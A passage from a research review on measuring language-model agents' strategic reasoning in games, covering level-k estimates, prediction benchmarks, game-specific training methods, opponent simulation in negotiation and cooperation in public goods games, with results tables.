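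Estimates of τ can also be very unstable. When Kader and Lee fitted the model to published human data, they got a τ of 0.00 for the standard beauty contest, 1.08 with *p* = 1/2, and 3.01 when the instructions left the number of players open. These were different groups of people, but they are unlikely to have differed by three steps of reasoning. For one reasoning model, the estimate was 4.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 4.23. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw guesses as well as τ. Kader and Lee also compared the full distributions of guesses from models and people.

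### Why depth is not competence

Suppose the players in a beauty contest average 36. The target is two-thirds of that, 24, so a level-2 guess of 22.2 misses by 1.8, a level-4 guess of 9.9 misses by 14.1, and the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 24. The best player here expects the others to think one or two steps ahead and goes just one step further. A high level shows that an agent can reason through many steps, but not that it chose the right number.

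An agent can reason more deeply than people and still mispredict them. Kader and Lee told the models that their opponents were human, and found that reasoning models often reason more deeply than people do. But Teo reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37, which puts the target just under 25, and that leading models in another study guessed around 18, too low because they reasoned more deeply than people did. Kader and Lee acknowledge that deeper reasoning doesn't always help, but they name the two-player beauty contest as an exception because the lower number always wins. That also makes 0 a safe guess, which an agent can find without predicting the other player.

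An agent's winnings don't reliably measure how well it predicts others. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which estimates an agent's level from its play in 15 small matrix games, describes a game in which one player picks at random and the other correctly predicts this and gives the best response. The random player averages 3 points and the predictor 0.5, although no one could have done better in the predictor's position.

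CHBench tested six models that are now old. Without a record of earlier rounds, their average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Each model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another, while its winnings varied a good deal. Liu and colleagues take the steady levels as a sign that the test is robust, but steadiness can also be a weakness, because an agent that adapts well should change its level when its opponent reasons more or less deeply. Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised the fitted level of all six, and letting them discuss the game with an adviser, another model of the same type, lowered it in five.

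### Testing the predictions themselves

Evaluators can avoid much of this by scoring the agent's predictions directly, as Xu and colleagues do in VS-Bench with 400 test positions from each of ten visual games. The best of their fifteen models, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, predicted 46.6% of next actions correctly, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. Its advantage over guessing varied widely by game. In the board game Breakthrough, o3 was right 29.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing, but in the video game Pong it did worse than chance.

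Misreading the screen explains only part of this, since o3 correctly identified 84.9% of what was on it. Some errors occurred because models didn't take the other player's point of view. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and models often predicted a teammate's move from cards that the teammate couldn't see.

Good predictions didn't guarantee good play. GPT-4.1 and a reasoning model from ByteDance's Doubao family predicted almost equally well, at 36.0% and 36.3%. But on a playing scale where random moves score 0 and the best available agent scores 100, GPT-4.1 scored 4.8 and the Doubao model 20.3. Even o3 scored 31.4, about half the average of 62.7 for 26 human players.

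All these scores come from 2025 models, and current ones may do much better. Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer models in August 2026, using the ring game and three adapted classics. When told how deeply their opponent reasoned, three of the models made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41% to 54%, but it tended to stop reasoning just one step too early, so it was within one level at least 91% of the time.

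In the other version, which is closer to a real negotiation, the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. The results were much more uneven. Even when the past moves contained little noise, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the modified 11–20 game, 55% to 66% in the ring game and 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay their bids. In a game where two players claim parts of a fixed sum, accuracy was below 3%.

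Zhang and Sarkar also had another model extract each player's stated beliefs from its written reasoning. Against the deepest opponents, the models usually predicted the opponent's next move correctly. The right reply was an extreme move, such as the lowest request allowed, but in 64 of 80 trials the models fell back on the level-0 move. They were failing to act on their predictions, and anyone who recorded only the moves would have mistaken this for bad prediction.

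### Remembering the answer

Another problem with famous games is that their solutions appear in decades of textbooks and papers, so a model may make the right move because it has read about the game. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* by removing the names and stories. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, tables of random payoffs for purely competitive two-player games and asked it to state how often each player should use each move.

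They scored the answers by exploitability, which is how much the players could gain by departing from the proposed strategies. If *A* is the table of payoffs to the row player, and **p** and **q** are the row and column players' strategies, then

exploitability = maxᵢ (*A***q**)ᵢ − minⱼ (**p**ᵀ*A*)ⱼ

The first term is the most the row player could earn against **q**, and the second is what the row player would earn by playing **p** against the column player's best reply. The two terms are equal at an equilibrium, so exploitability there is 0. Nie and colleagues divided exploitability by twice the range of payoffs and counted a score below 0.10 as a success. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. If one player instead chooses heads 60% of the time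 while the other stays at half, the score is 0.05, which counts as a success, but at 80% the score is 0.15, which counts as a failure.

This measure is fairer than checking whether the model's answer matches an equilibrium solver's. Nie and colleagues prove that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies (before the division) changes by at most 2δ. A solver's answer can change sharply after a tiny change in the payoffs, so a matching test could fail a good strategy.

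The model was perfect on textbook games. On the anonymous tables, it succeeded in 34% of games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though Nie and colleagues counted the best of four attempts. Always choosing the move whose worst possible outcome was best succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of the same games. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%, perhaps because it copied the pattern of the examples instead of working out the new game.

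Nie and colleagues then tested whether the model could learn to do the calculation, training it only on games with two or three moves. Copies trained on a solver's answers succeeded in 61% of five-move games. Copies that received only the exploitability score as a reward averaged 37%, though the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. On first attempts alone, the figures were 33% and 21%. Reordering the moves or rescaling the payoffs, which changes nothing important about a game, barely changed the trained models' scores. This is good evidence that they had learned something more general than the payoff tables they had seen.

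Both kinds of training stopped working at about twelve moves per player, and the checks on this failure are worth copying:

- **Longer prompts:** Adding irrelevant text to three-move games, until they were as long as twelve-move games, still left 83% success.
- **Useless moves:** Adding nine moves per player that a rational player would never use left 95% success for the models trained on solver answers.
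- **Random moves:** Adding nine random moves per player instead cut success to 6%, close to the 1% for ordinary twelve-move games.

So neither the length of the prompt nor the size of the table was enough to explain the failure. The harder calculation and the difficulty of writing out the answer remained possible causes. Difficulty writing out the answer can badly distort a test. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored about 1% overall, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so we can infer little about its reasoning from its score. Evaluators should always report the share of valid answers.

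The study mostly covers one small model, and computing an equilibrium is not the same as predicting a particular opponent. Its result is more a reason to be cautious about famous games than a judgment of today's best models. Shadarevian and colleagues, who generate new betting games for each test, found that frontier models played as well as an equilibrium strategy in 27 games they had solved exactly, while weaker models lost to it. Their ranking of the models also predicted results in six new games, including a market and a negotiation, even after they accounted for general capability. This is some evidence that a strategic score measures more than general capability.

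The ranking may still reflect planning more than prediction. The best models led by the widest margins in games where a good move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds, and reasoning about the opponent didn't yet help in single deals. In a separate test, models gained about 0.7 chips a game when told their opponent's strategy, compared with a gap of about 3 chips between the best and worst models. They evidently couldn't work out all of that strategy themselves.

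### Changing the numbers, the wording and the opponents

Changing one number is an easier way to check for memorised answers. With *p* = 4/3 in the beauty contest, each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 and eventually to the limit of 100. All six models that Kader and Lee tested did badly in this version, and the highest τ fell from 4.42 to 0.95. The models had correctly answered questions about its rules and best responses, so they could do the arithmetic. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which the guesses fall. We can't test this explanation against the human data, because the estimates of τ for people were close to zero in both versions.

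The wording of the instructions can change how models play a game even when the rules stay the same. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had five models play a horse-racing game in which the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the remaining horses at random. Models are poor at choosing randomly, so the program offered them a random pick each round, which they could accept or ignore. The stronger models usually accepted it when told that random choice was the equilibrium. When the instructions contained an old story about a clever racing strategy, even strong models sometimes ignored the pick and followed a predictable plan. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per wording, so the details are uncertain, but an evaluator who tested only one wording would have missed the effect.

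Yang also found that strong models stopped randomising against weak, predictable ones and exploited their habits. A test that counted every departure from equilibrium as a mistake would have penalised them for adapting well. Weak opponents can also inflate scores. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player beauty contest against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. Any lower guess would have won, so a win was almost no evidence of how deeply a person had thought.

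The assumed starting point can also be wrong. A guess of 22 looks like level 2 if evaluators assume that naive players average 50, but it takes only one step of reasoning for an agent that expects them to average 33. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning*, used messages between teammates to find out how people expect naive players to act. In a variant of the 11–20 game, these expectations differed from what naive players did, and neither matched the usual assumption about level 0. Evaluators can guard against this error by asking the agent what it expects the others to do, as Zhang and Sarkar did with written reasoning.

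It also matters whom the agent believes it is playing. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses beauty-contest instructions that differ only in whether they name humans or AI models as the opponents. If the guess stays the same, the agent either ignores this information or expects both groups to play alike. If it changes, the evaluator still has to compare each guess with what real opponents of that kind choose, because the agent may be adjusting to a wrong stereotype.

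## Testing whether reasoning training raises strategic competence

Reasoning models usually beat standard models in games that reward prediction, but this doesn't show that reasoning training is the cause, because a model released a year later has usually changed in many other ways too. Knowing the cause would help operators plan. If training on mathematics and code also makes agents better at predicting people, operators should expect the skill to improve with each new model, even if no developer aims for it. If only training on games improves it, operators can watch for that kind of training instead.

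### Four designs

Researchers have looked for an effect in four ways, which support different conclusions.

| Design | What differs | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare different models** | Training, size, data, age and test-time compute | One group is better, for whatever reason |
| **Vary one model's reasoning effort** | Test-time compute | Thinking longer helps this model |
| **Compare one model before and after reasoning training** | Training, plus test-time compute unless researchers fix it | The training raised the ability |
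| **Train a model on strategic games** | Training on games | Some training can raise the ability, though perhaps not the ordinary kind |

If reasoning training caused a gain, the same model would have scored lower without it. Only a before-and-after comparison tests that model without the training.

Even then, researchers have to control how much the model thinks, because reasoning training tends to make models write more before they answer. Suppose a model averages 1.0 steps of strategic reasoning before training, whether it can use 500 tokens or 5,000. After training, it averages 1.1 steps with 500 tokens and 2.5 with 5,000. Someone who tested only the trained model would attribute the gain of 1.4 steps to the extra thinking. Testing both models at both limits shows that the untrained model did no better with the extra tokens, so the training must have taught it to use them.

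### Three standard and three reasoning models

In the main comparison of different models, Kader and Lee took one standard and one reasoning model from each of three companies and collected 100 plays from each model in every version of the beauty contest. The table gives their estimates of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, for the standard version and two other games. The dashes mark the two models that failed the best-response questions in the guessing game.

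| | Beauty contest | Guessing game | Money request game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.39 | – | 0.91 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 0.86 | – | 0.00 |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking (reasoning)** | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| **People** | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

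In the standard beauty contest, each reasoning model scored between 1.1 and 2.0 steps higher than the same company's standard model. Kader and Lee also tried five variants, changing the multiplier, the number of players or the statistic that sets the target. Across all six versions, the reasoning model had the higher τ in 15 of 18 pairings, and two pairings tied at zero. In the remaining pairing, where the target depended on the median guess instead of the average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.87 and its reasoning successor scored 2.45.

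The gap is clearest in the guessing game, where the 95% confidence intervals for o1-preview (1.78 to 4.08) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.00 to 1.43) don't overlap. o1-preview's lead over people is less certain because its interval overlaps with the human one (0.81 to 3.00). Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than people.

However, the reasoning models' gains mostly disappeared after a small change in the rules. With a multiplier of 4/3, every model did badly, and only o1-preview had a τ above zero.

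In the money request game, people averaged about two more steps of reasoning than the best model. GPT-4, a standard model, came close to the two best reasoning models and beat Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking. o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking often made requests that looked safe or random. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score of 1.00 may be too low, because its requests formed more than one cluster and the formula behind τ fits such data badly. Under the simpler level-*k* model, it scored about the same as people or higher.

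Kader and Lee also tested learning from feedback. Groups of eleven copies of one model played the beauty contest for ten rounds and saw the average and the target after each round. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to the equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there sooner. A much simpler habit than learning to predict the others would also produce this convergence. If every copy starts at 50 and then repeats the last target, the guesses fall by a third each round and reach 1.3 by round ten.

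It is hard to say how much of the overall gap comes from reasoning training. GPT-4 came out 18 months before o1-preview, so the two probably differ in data, size and much else, and the reasoning models also did more thinking when they answered. Kader and Lee call reasoning training the most likely explanation. That is reasonable, since the pattern appears at three companies, but all three were also improving their models in other ways. It is also doubtful that Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be labeled "standard". Kader and Lee decline to explain its results because Anthropic hasn't published how the model acquired its reasoning skills.

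Repeating the study with current models wouldn't settle whether reasoning training raises strategic competence. If later standard models have learned from reasoning data, as Kader and Lee suspect, then both groups have had some of that training, and the gap between them could close even if the training works.

In recent matches between two reasoning models, which one did better depended on the game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a November study that ranks language-model agents, includes 378 matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 in four board games, including checkers, though it lost all eight of its chess matches. Sol won at poker by 118 to 82 and did better in bargaining, with eight wins, twelve draws and two losses.

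In the four board games, poker and bargaining, the winner used roughly twice as many reasoning tokens per turn as the loser. Thinking longer may help models win, or models may think longer in games that suit them. In the Coin Game, Opus used three times as many tokens as Sol, but each won seven games and they drew 26. An operator can't predict much about how an agent will bargain from the label "reasoning model" or a good record at checkers.

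### Following one model through training

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so researchers can compare a model before and after a stage at little expense. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, used a free online GPU to test how five versions of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, react to a record of their own failed move. The versions differ only in their later training. Small models often become more likely to repeat an illegal move after a program rejects it, largely because the move now appears in the text they are continuing.

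The base version of OLMo already showed this effect. Preference tuning, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, removed most of it before reinforcement learning began. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions could easily have attributed the change to the wrong stage.

*Coopshift* (2026) applies the same design to 21 model versions from seven families. It calculates the difference between training stages within each family before averaging, so lasting differences between families cancel out. One family, DeepSeekMath, consists of mathematics models and ends with a reinforcement learning stage, so comparing its stages is close to the comparison needed here. But the games measure how often models cooperate, which reflects disposition rather than strategic competence.

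Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained their own chess models, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, so they could control every stage of training. The models learned first from human games, then from written-out lines of play, and finally through reinforcement learning on puzzles, where they earned a reward only if they got every move right. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt. In the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

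These two measures can easily come apart. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *q* on each attempt, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* = 0.2, the model has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Training that raised *q* to 0.8 would quadruple its chance of success on the first attempt but add less than three percentage points to its chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The training would make the model more reliable at something it could already do.

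Shen and colleagues found this on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, training also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played, though it reinforced some wrong moves. The distinction matters less to an operator than to a theorist, because an agent usually gets only one attempt at a negotiation.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved language models' chess moves. Models that had learned to name the best move directly played well, but their stated reasoning was unfaithful. Models that had learned from sequences of several moves played about as well and reasoned faithfully. An evaluator who infers an agent's predictions from its stated reasoning therefore needs evidence that the reasoning reflects how the agent chooses.

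Chess puzzles test looking ahead more than predicting an opponent, because the best move is the same whoever the opponent is and the puzzle supplies the replies. A direct test would compare how well a model predicts particular opponents before and after training on mathematics and code, with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed. None of these four studies does that. Suitable models are already public, so the test should be affordable, at least for small models.

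### Training on strategic games

Two methods from 2026 train models directly on games, and both are based on the view that ordinary reasoning training leaves gaps in strategic reasoning. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods don't teach a model to foresee what its counterpart will do. *Strat-Reasoner* similarly criticizes methods that leave other agents out of the reasoning.

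Some of the evidence for a gap comes from Taboo, a game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word and the defender tries to guess the word first. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 did well as the defender and badly as the attacker. They conclude that o3 is good at interpreting an opponent but poor at predicting and steering one. They may be right, but any model will look worse as an attacker if defending is easier.

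Their second game is cooperative. A speaker names one feature of a target object at a time, and a listener tries to identify the object in as few turns as possible. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The literal meaning leaves two candidates. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so a listener who thinks about the speaker's choice will pick the blue square.

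Wang and colleagues first had two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, imitate example dialogues that stronger models had written. They then used reinforcement learning on games that each model played against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever earned it more reward, without asking how the counterpart will adjust. Their method, Foresight Policy Optimization, adds a term for that adjustment:

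change in weights = α × (*G* − β*D* + η*F*)

*G* is the direction that raises the agent's own reward, *D* penalises drifting too far from the earlier model, and α, β and η set the size of each effect. The new term, *F*, combines two quantities. One is how a change in the agent's behaviour would alter what its counterpart learns next, and the other is how much the agent's own result depends on the counterpart's behaviour. If either quantity is zero, *F* is also zero and the training is ordinary.

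The table shows average scores on seven unseen games after training on both Taboo and the speaker-listener game. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| **Imitation only** | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| **Imitation, then PPO** | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| **Imitation, then Foresight Policy Optimization** | 60.1 | 64.3 |

Llama gains 8.6 points in total and Qwen gains 6.6. The Qwen figure uses an average of 57.7 for the original model, calculated from its seven scores. Wang and colleagues print that average as 51.5, which would nearly double the gain. Imitation alone produced about half or more of each model's gain. The foresight term had a modest advantage over PPO with both models, 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen.

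The improvement was also uneven. Llama's score more than doubled in the game Battle but fell from 28.9 to 13.3 in the auction. Qwen's score in the beauty contest fell from 95.3 to 94.1. This benchmark scores the beauty contest by distance from the equilibrium, as Zhang and Sarkar point out, so even a higher score would not have shown that Qwen predicted real players better.

GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use for reasoning training, failed on the speaker-listener game, which supports the complaint about ordinary methods. GRPO grades each attempt against the average of a group of attempts. Wang and colleagues suspect that it therefore penalized pairs that found the right object but took slightly longer than average.

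*Strat-Reasoner* rewards the prediction itself. On each turn, the model writes down four things: what the opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends, and what the opponent will do next. During training, a judge compares the model's beliefs with the opponent's own written reasoning and its next move. Each of the three comparisons gets a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1, and

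reasoning score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) ÷ 3

The training program compares this score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, then adds the weighted result to the ordinary signal from winning and losing. The opponent's private reasoning is available only in training, not in real games.

The model was Qwen3-4B, which already had a reasoning mode. It trained on noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The unseen games were similar but harder: Connect Four, a larger poker game and a larger version of Hanabi. SPIRAL and MARSHAL are earlier methods that train models by self-play. The figures below average the scores that *Strat-Reasoner* reports for each set of games.

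| | Training games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 67.1 | 59.2 |
| **SPIRAL** | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| **MARSHAL** | 76.9 | 68.0 |
| **Strat-Reasoner** | 84.0 | 70.2 |

The model trained with the new method gained 17 points on the training games and 11 on the unseen ones. MARSHAL gained 9 points on the unseen games without any reward for predicting the opponent's thoughts. The comparison may slightly favor the new method, because its agents played in the same turn order as in training.

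An experiment on the small Hanabi game gives better evidence that the prediction reward helps. A model trained with the four-part format but without the reward for accurate beliefs did not improve on the baseline, so the format alone wasn't enough, at least in that game.

The test opponents limit what the adversarial scores can show. In the poker games, the opponent was a program that plays a Nash equilibrium. Nobody can beat such a program on average in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, so a high score means the agent made few mistakes, not that it worked out how this opponent plays. Hanabi is more informative because players need to interpret one another's moves.

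Higher scores after game training may not reflect strategic reasoning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines the internal representations of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learn noughts and crosses. It finds that the models improved by making better use of features in the prompt and did not develop higher-level strategic reasoning. These models are very small, so the result may not hold for larger ones, but it is a good reason to give more weight to scores on unseen games than to scores on the training games.

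### Simulating the opponent at test time

Developers can also leave a model's weights alone and change how it uses its thinking time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, do this for agents that negotiate with the same counterpart again and again. Before each message, their agent goes through four steps:

1. A second model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the counterpart behaves and plays its part.
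2. The agent thinks of five strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each draft against the imitation counterpart.
4. It sends the message that earned the most in simulation.

When the imitation's predictions of the counterpart's replies are uncertain, they are biased towards replies that favour the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the real response.

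Liu and colleagues prove that no single way of negotiating is best against every counterpart, which is a reason to adapt during use as well as in training. They also prove that errors in the imitation add up at worst, without multiplying. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is the largest error in the imitation's predictions on a given turn, then

loss from planning against the imitation ≤ sum of ε over the counterpart's turns

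With five replies to predict and an error of at most 0.02 on each, the best plan against the imitation loses at most 0.10, or $2 in a sale with a surplus of $20. The agent may also miss the best plan because it tries only five drafts.

The tests used a buyer-seller game and a game in which two agents exchange resources. Agents without the method rarely learned much. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with a full record of earlier negotiations, they usually earned about as much in the last five as in the first five. Most models did improve in the beauty contest, but there they were told the winning target after every round.

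Opponent simulation raised average earnings for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in all twelve combinations of model, game and role. It was the best method in eleven of them, though some leads were tiny. Switching on Claude's or Qwen's thinking mode alone lowered average earnings in four of eight cases. Only one of those drops was larger than its margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that extra thinking didn't reliably help.

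Liu and colleagues also put all four steps into one long prompt and let the model simulate the counterpart within its own reasoning. The single prompt did worse than separate simulation in eleven of the twelve cases. The models could evidently imitate a counterpart usefully, but did so better when a program assigned it as a separate task. An evaluator who tests the model alone could therefore underestimate an agent that runs inside such a program.

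*SOM* has the model suggest, after each of the opponent's actions, what might have led to it, such as a belief about the agent's cards. The program stores these suggestions in a diagram that runs from observations through beliefs to actions, and keeps only the ones that recur most often. The model then follows the diagram step by step to predict the next action. *SOM* reports better results than other prompting methods across several games, again without retraining.

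What a model thinks about may matter as much as how long it thinks. Zhang and Sarkar asked four models to infer an opponent's level from its past moves. Each model did better in trials where it wrote about what the opponent expected it to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy was 21.4% in those trials and 10.4% in the others. But this habit doesn't explain which model was best. DeepSeek wrote this way in 66% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, yet Sonnet's overall accuracy works out slightly higher, at about 21% against 18%.

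### How strong the evidence is

Reasoning training probably raises strategic competence somewhat, but the evidence that it does so by itself is weak. The evidence is stronger for deliberate training on games and for opponent simulation.

| Claim | Type of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models reason more steps ahead than standard models** | Comparison of different models | Moderate for models up to 2025, but it varies by game |
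| **Longer thinking alone improves strategic play** | One model with thinking on or off | Mixed |
| **Ordinary reasoning training causes the improvement** | Before-and-after comparison | Weak, because the closest studies measure chess, cooperation or repeated mistakes |
| **Training on games improves play in unseen games** | Direct training with baselines | Moderate for small models and similar games |
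| **Training on games improves prediction of particular opponents** | Direct training with a prediction reward | Weak to moderate, resting largely on one Hanabi experiment |
| **Opponent simulation improves repeated negotiation** | Same model with and without simulation | Moderate, from one study of two games |

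## Separating what an agent can do from what it tends to do

An agent that keeps everything for itself in a game about sharing may have misread the rules, failed to foresee how the others would react, or understood the game and preferred to keep what it had. Its cooperation score is low in every case, but the remedies differ. Greater capability might fix a misunderstanding, but it may only make an agent that already understands the game better at exploiting others.

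A high score is ambiguous too, because a selfish agent may cooperate in the hope of being repaid, and a confused one by mistake.

### Changing the test to find the cause

Evaluators can separate inability from unwillingness by changing one feature of a test and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

| Change to the test | If the agent can't cooperate | If the agent won't cooperate |
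|---|---|---|
| **Make cooperation pay best whatever others do** | It still makes mistakes | It cooperates |
| **Automate the difficult part of the task** | It does much better | It still holds back |
| **Pay a small bonus for helping** | It improves little | It helps more, if it values its own earnings |

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses the harmony game for the first of these checks. Cooperating in such a game might earn 5 or 2 points, depending on the counterpart's move, while defecting would earn 3 or 1 against the same moves, so even a selfish agent should cooperate. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, did so every time, though with only one run per condition. If they defect in a prisoner's dilemma, they have probably not misread the payoffs. Not all the standard models passed, which makes their cooperation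 in a real dilemma harder to interpret.

### A shared pool with seven agents

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported that reasoning models cooperate less than standard ones. They had seven agents, all running on the same model, play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the pool's *N* members, so an agent that contributed *c* earned

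payoff = (20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) ÷ *N*

With all seven agents in one pool, a contribution of 20 tokens returns 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7 = 4.57 tokens to the giver, so the giver loses 15.43 tokens whatever the others do. But if all seven give everything, each ends with 32 tokens instead of 20.

The agents also chose between two groups each round, each with its own pool. How much an agent loses by giving depends on how many agents share its pool. An agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back 16 from its own contribution if it shares the pool with one other agent and 32 if it is alone, so even a selfish agent should give everything when it is alone.

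In one of the groups, each member had 20 further tokens to spend on reacting to the others' contributions. Each token spent either added one to another member's earnings or removed three. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues calculate that, including these extra tokens, an agent would earn 52 a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

| | Average contribution | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
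|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.71 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.88 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.34 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.71 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort (reasoning)** | 12.57 | 30% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning)** | 11.07 | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort (reasoning)** | 9.28 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 9.24 | 51% | 43.5 |
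| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 5.39 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every standard model gave more than every reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B gave slightly more than the 18.3 tokens people averaged in the experiment that inspired this one.

o3-mini's contributions rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens, but they should have fallen if thinking longer made a model more selfish. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which contributions swung between high and low, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

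Despite its larger contributions, that group earned less than if nobody had given anything. Contributions of 12.57 tokens should have left each agent with about 47.5 a round, but the agents earned 37.0. Punishment is the likely cause, because each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. High-effort o3-mini was the most cooperative of the reasoning models by average contribution, but it earned the least of any model in the table.

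The agents' stated reasons give some clues about how well they understood the payoffs. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round in a group of two or more. A Llama agent wrote that giving all its tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That is false for a single round, although the agent also hoped to influence how others rewarded it. Some of Llama's generosity may therefore have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

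A variation on the rules supports this suspicion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier to 1.2 and to 2.5, so in a group of seven, an agent that contributed 20 tokens got back 3.43 or 7.14 of them. Llama gave about 94% of its tokens at every multiplier. o1-mini gave less than before in both variations, and it gave least, only 1.43 tokens, at 2.5, when contributions returned the most. Neither model followed the incentive closely, though each variation was a single run.

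The prompts also didn't tell the agents what to achieve, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wanted to see what the models would do by default. But the prompts asked for the best strategy and showed each agent its running total, and the sample record of past rounds includes the agent's rank. An agent could reasonably take this for a contest. o1-mini and Llama may therefore have differed in how they understood the task rather than in how willing they were to help the group. When the instructions described a community project, the share of o1-mini's contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%, again in one run.

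### Similar skill, different cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that they differed much more in how often they cooperated than in how skilled they were. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Affonso's published rates give a coefficient of about 0.5 for cooperation.

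This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't simply rise or fall with general strategic skill, but weaker evidence that the models are equally skilled, because an insensitive test would also produce similar scores. At least one of the five games behind the depth score is flawed. In Affonso's description of the money request game, both players receive what they ask for if their requests total 20 or less, but the smallest possible request is 11, so the total is always at least 22. He also gives 15 each as the equilibrium, although either player would then do better by asking for 14.

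How a model responds to its counterpart reveals more than its average cooperation rate. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its counterpart cooperated and after its counterpart defected. He also tracked cooperation over ten-round games whose length the players knew. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
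|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

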